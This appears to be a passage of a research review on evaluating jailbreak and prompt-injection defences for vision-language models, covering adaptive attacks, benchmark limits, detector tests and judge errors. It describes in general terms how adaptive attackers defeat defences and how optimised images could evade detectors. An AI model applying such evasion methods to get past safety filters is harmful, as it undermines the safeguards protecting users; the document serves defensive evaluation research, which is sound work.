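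The strongest evidence that the lesson carries over to language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

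Those results mainly concern text, which is harder to attack than images. Chen and colleagues repeat a more hopeful conclusion from a 2023 study by Neel Jain and colleagues, that simple text defences work and are difficult for attackers to adapt to because optimising text takes so much computation. Even if that were still true of text, it would offer little reassurance about models that accept images, because images take much less computation to optimise.

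### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Liu, Cui and colleagues write that researchers typically test multimodal defences on only a limited set of attacks, and they call for a comprehensive benchmark with a wide variety of attacks and scenarios. The five papers they cite for this all defend image generators, although 18 of the 48 defences in their summary table are for models that take pictures and text and answer in text.

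A larger benchmark would help, but robustness depends on the worst case. The highest success rate among a hundred known attacks is only a lower bound on the highest rate among all possible attacks. A developer can reduce the success rate of those hundred attacks by training on them or similar ones, without changing the highest rate among all possible attacks. The network that scored 95.1 percent against single-step attacks and zero against a stronger one is an extreme example.

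VoiceShield shows the same thing in a newer model. The audio filter stopped jailbreak prompts read aloud but not requests in varied voices, even though nobody had adapted those requests to the filter.

Stored images make the problem worse for multimodal models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks optimised against one model often stop working when that model is changed, even if the change has nothing to do with safety. If a benchmark contains images computed against the standard version of LLaVA, a developer who retrains LLaVA on some extra captions might see the attack success rate drop sharply and wrongly conclude that the retraining protects against jailbreaks. A test of a defence therefore has to include new images computed against the defended model.

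That part can be standardised too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled a fixed set of attack methods that compute new images for each classifier. They ran them on more than 50 published models and found lower robustness than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Such a benchmark gives comparable results and catches many weak defences. It can still miss a flaw specific to one defence, which is why Tramèr and colleagues designed separate attacks for each of the thirteen defences they tested.

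Fixed datasets can still show whether a new version of a model has become worse at refusing familiar attacks. The typographic attacks in them become outdated more slowly because they were not computed against a particular model. A high success rate on a fixed dataset is conclusive evidence of a weakness, but a low rate is not enough to show that a model is robust.

### What the surveys report about defences

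The surveys' defence chapters do little to help readers tell tested defences from untested ones. For each of the 48 defences they cover, Liu, Cui and colleagues list where the paper appeared, where in the model the defence acts, which kind of model it protects and what it contributes. They do not list how much it reduced the attack success rate, which attacks its inventors tested it against, or whether anyone tried to adapt an attack to it. Their table therefore includes a word blacklist, Sim-CLIP and a method that rewrites answers without showing how well each was tested.

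Chen and colleagues mostly repeat what each paper claimed. They write that Zhou and colleagues' defence, a short text added to the user's input, "remains unbreachable even if an attacker modifies the input". They give no test or figure to support this very strong claim about adaptive attackers. They also say that evaluations have validated JailGuard and that it outperforms other methods, again without a number.

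Their categories are also unreliable. They include AdaShield and JailBreakV-28K among the defences based on fine-tuning, but they themselves describe AdaShield as requiring no fine-tuning, and JailBreakV-28K is a collection of attacks for testing models. Jiang and colleagues list MM-SafetyBench, also a test, among the defences, and describe *Stop Reasoning* as an attack in one chapter and as a defence in another. These may be simple slips, but a reader looking for defences could waste time on a collection of attacks that cannot protect a model.

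Jiang and colleagues' defence chapter is a few short paragraphs with no success rates. They acknowledge that researchers test attacks on different models with inconsistent metrics, and that most defences address only one type of input. Like Liu, Cui and colleagues, they ask for common evaluation standards.

Jain and colleagues come closest to the older field's view. They match each type of defence to the attacks it could plausibly stop and warn at several points about attackers who adapt, for example by spreading a malicious instruction over several kinds of input. They also write that reported defences often suit one class of attack and may not generalise. They say their survey concentrates on attacks, which is a fair reason for a short chapter on defences. But they give no figures for individual defences, such as Robust CLIP, and do not say which ones have survived an adaptive test, although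 their appendix reports how well dozens of attacks worked, including one on Bard.

Liu, Cui and colleagues could most easily have passed on what the older field learned by adding a column to their table stating who had attacked each defence and what the attackers knew about it. Many of the cells would probably have been empty, and readers would have seen which defences lacked such tests.

### Detecting unfamiliar attacks

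Much recent work is on detecting jailbreaks before the model answers. A good detector must catch attacks its developers have not seen and avoid blocking ordinary users. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows how easily a test can overstate a detector's ability to do either.

The paper starts from the test used for an earlier detector, JailDAM. A detector learns what normal inputs look like from 414 harmless picture questions, four-fifths of a collection called MM-Vet-v2. It then has to tell the remaining fifth from attacks in three other collections, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K. The score is the percent chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so guessing would score 50.

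| Detector | Model that supplies the vectors | All attacks | FigStep only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| GradSafe | LLaVA | 85.1 | 68.0 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| Distance from normal inputs | FLAVA | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Distance from normal inputs | LLaVA | 99.4 | 99.6 |

The very simple method in the last two rows takes a vector for each input and measures its distance from the average of the 414 harmless ones, giving more weight to directions in which harmless inputs vary little. It nearly solved the test, which made the researchers suspicious of the test itself. All the harmless inputs came from one collection, MM-Vet-v2, so a detector could do well by recognising that collection and flagging everything else. Such a detector would also flag harmless questions of an unfamiliar kind, and the researchers report that detectors trained only on harmless inputs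 tend to do this.

Their own method learns from harmful examples as well as harmless ones. It scores an input by its distance from the nearest group of harmless examples minus its distance from the nearest group of harmful ones, so an unusual but harmless question, far from both, should not score high. It measures these distances using vectors from the model's middle layers, taken at the last token before the answer begins. The researchers chose the layers using pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, to reduce the risk of mistaking differences in topic for differences in intent. They report that the method beat earlier detectors on mixed data that included types of attack it had not trained on.

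One paper argues that the best evidence of a jailbreak is in the internal vectors of the model under attack. Its table supports this only weakly, because vectors from FLAVA, a separate model, worked almost as well as those from LLaVA, the model under attack. Both results may be due more to differences between the datasets than to how the models represent harm.

Testing on unfamiliar attacks is stricter than testing on familiar ones, but it is still not an adaptive evaluation. FigStep was not designed to get past this detector. An attacker with white-box access could look for an image that jailbreaks the model and also lands near the harmless examples, which is the kind of attack that defeated all ten detectors in 2017. Those older results are a good reason to test whether such images are easy to find for a vision-language model.

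A detector that catches most jailbreak attempts can still block far more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose one message in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt, and a detector catches 95 percent of the attempts but wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. Out of 100,000 messages, it catches 95 attempts and blocks 999 harmless messages, more than ten for every attempt it catches. Liu, Cui and colleagues observe that defences of this type often flag harmless inputs, but none of the measures of usefulness in their survey would show this. Those measures are the fluency of prompts, the quality of generated pictures and the match between pictures and descriptions. Chen and colleagues compare the model's picture descriptions with reference descriptions, which could reveal a refusal only if the test included a picture that triggers one.

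The trade-off can be better than the example suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters on both the input and the output of a text model from Anthropic. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break an early version, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because human testers are adaptive attackers, who change their approach after every failure. However, the early version refused far more harmless requests than a later one, which increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 percent. The two findings therefore describe different systems, and neither covers pictures or sound.

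### Judging success without an exact definition of harm

Several researchers who built the older tests doubt that those tests will carry over smoothly. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress was slow even on the simple problem of small changes to pictures, and that research on language models now faces problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress.

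Success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on a classifier. An attack on a classifier must keep its change to the input within a limit ε and cause a wrong label, and a computer can check both conditions. Nobody has a formula for harm, so researchers who test jailbreaks must rely on a judge, and judges make mistakes. For example, a phrase list that counts "I am sorry" as a refusal misses jailbreaks in which the model apologizes and then answers in full.

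Chen and colleagues point out that judges can also overstate an attack's success by counting answers that a jailbroken model has invented, which look dangerous but would not work. They recommend BABYBLUE, a framework by Mei and colleagues that first checks whether an answer looks harmful, then whether it is coherent and relevant to the request, and finally whether its instructions could be carried out, whether its facts are right and whether its language is toxic.

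Such errors distort the measured success rate most when a defence works. Suppose a judge recognises every harmful answer but also marks 5 percent of harmless answers as harmful. An attack that truly succeeds 60 percent of the time would be measured at 62 percent. If a defence cuts the true rate to 2 percent, the measured rate would be about 7 percent, more than three times the true rate.

Adaptive evaluation magnifies the error because attackers need many tries. With the same judge, ten tries at a request that the model never answers harmfully have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false success, if the errors are independent. The problem is worse when the attack is guided by the judge's score, since it may end up searching for answers that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. In research on classifiers, more attempts made a test stricter without making it less accurate, but in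 jailbreak research someone has to check the apparent successes by hand or with a second judge that the attack never had access to.

The choice of attack is also less settled. Mądry and colleagues could propose projected gradient descent as a standard because it reached similar loss values from different starting points. Nobody has shown anything comparable for jailbreaks, where the attacker can change the wording, the picture or both, and where success can depend heavily on the choice of target text, as it did in Rando and colleagues' earlier work on Chameleon. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than it was for a classifier.

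These objections weaken the older field's measurements more than its reasoning. A vague definition of harm makes it hard to tell whether a defence stops 90 or 95 percent of attacks, but it does not make a defence tested only on old attacks any more trustworthy. The vagueness also matters little when a defence fails badly. For most of the twelve defences in 2025, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 90 percent once attackers adapted, and errors by the judge cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

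Researchers can also keep part of the test exact by asking, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did, whether an image can make a model produce particular words. A computer can check this without judging harm. The test gives a clear result for a defence that is claimed to stop optimised images, and developers can repeat it with stronger attacks as they appear, though passing it would not make a model safe.
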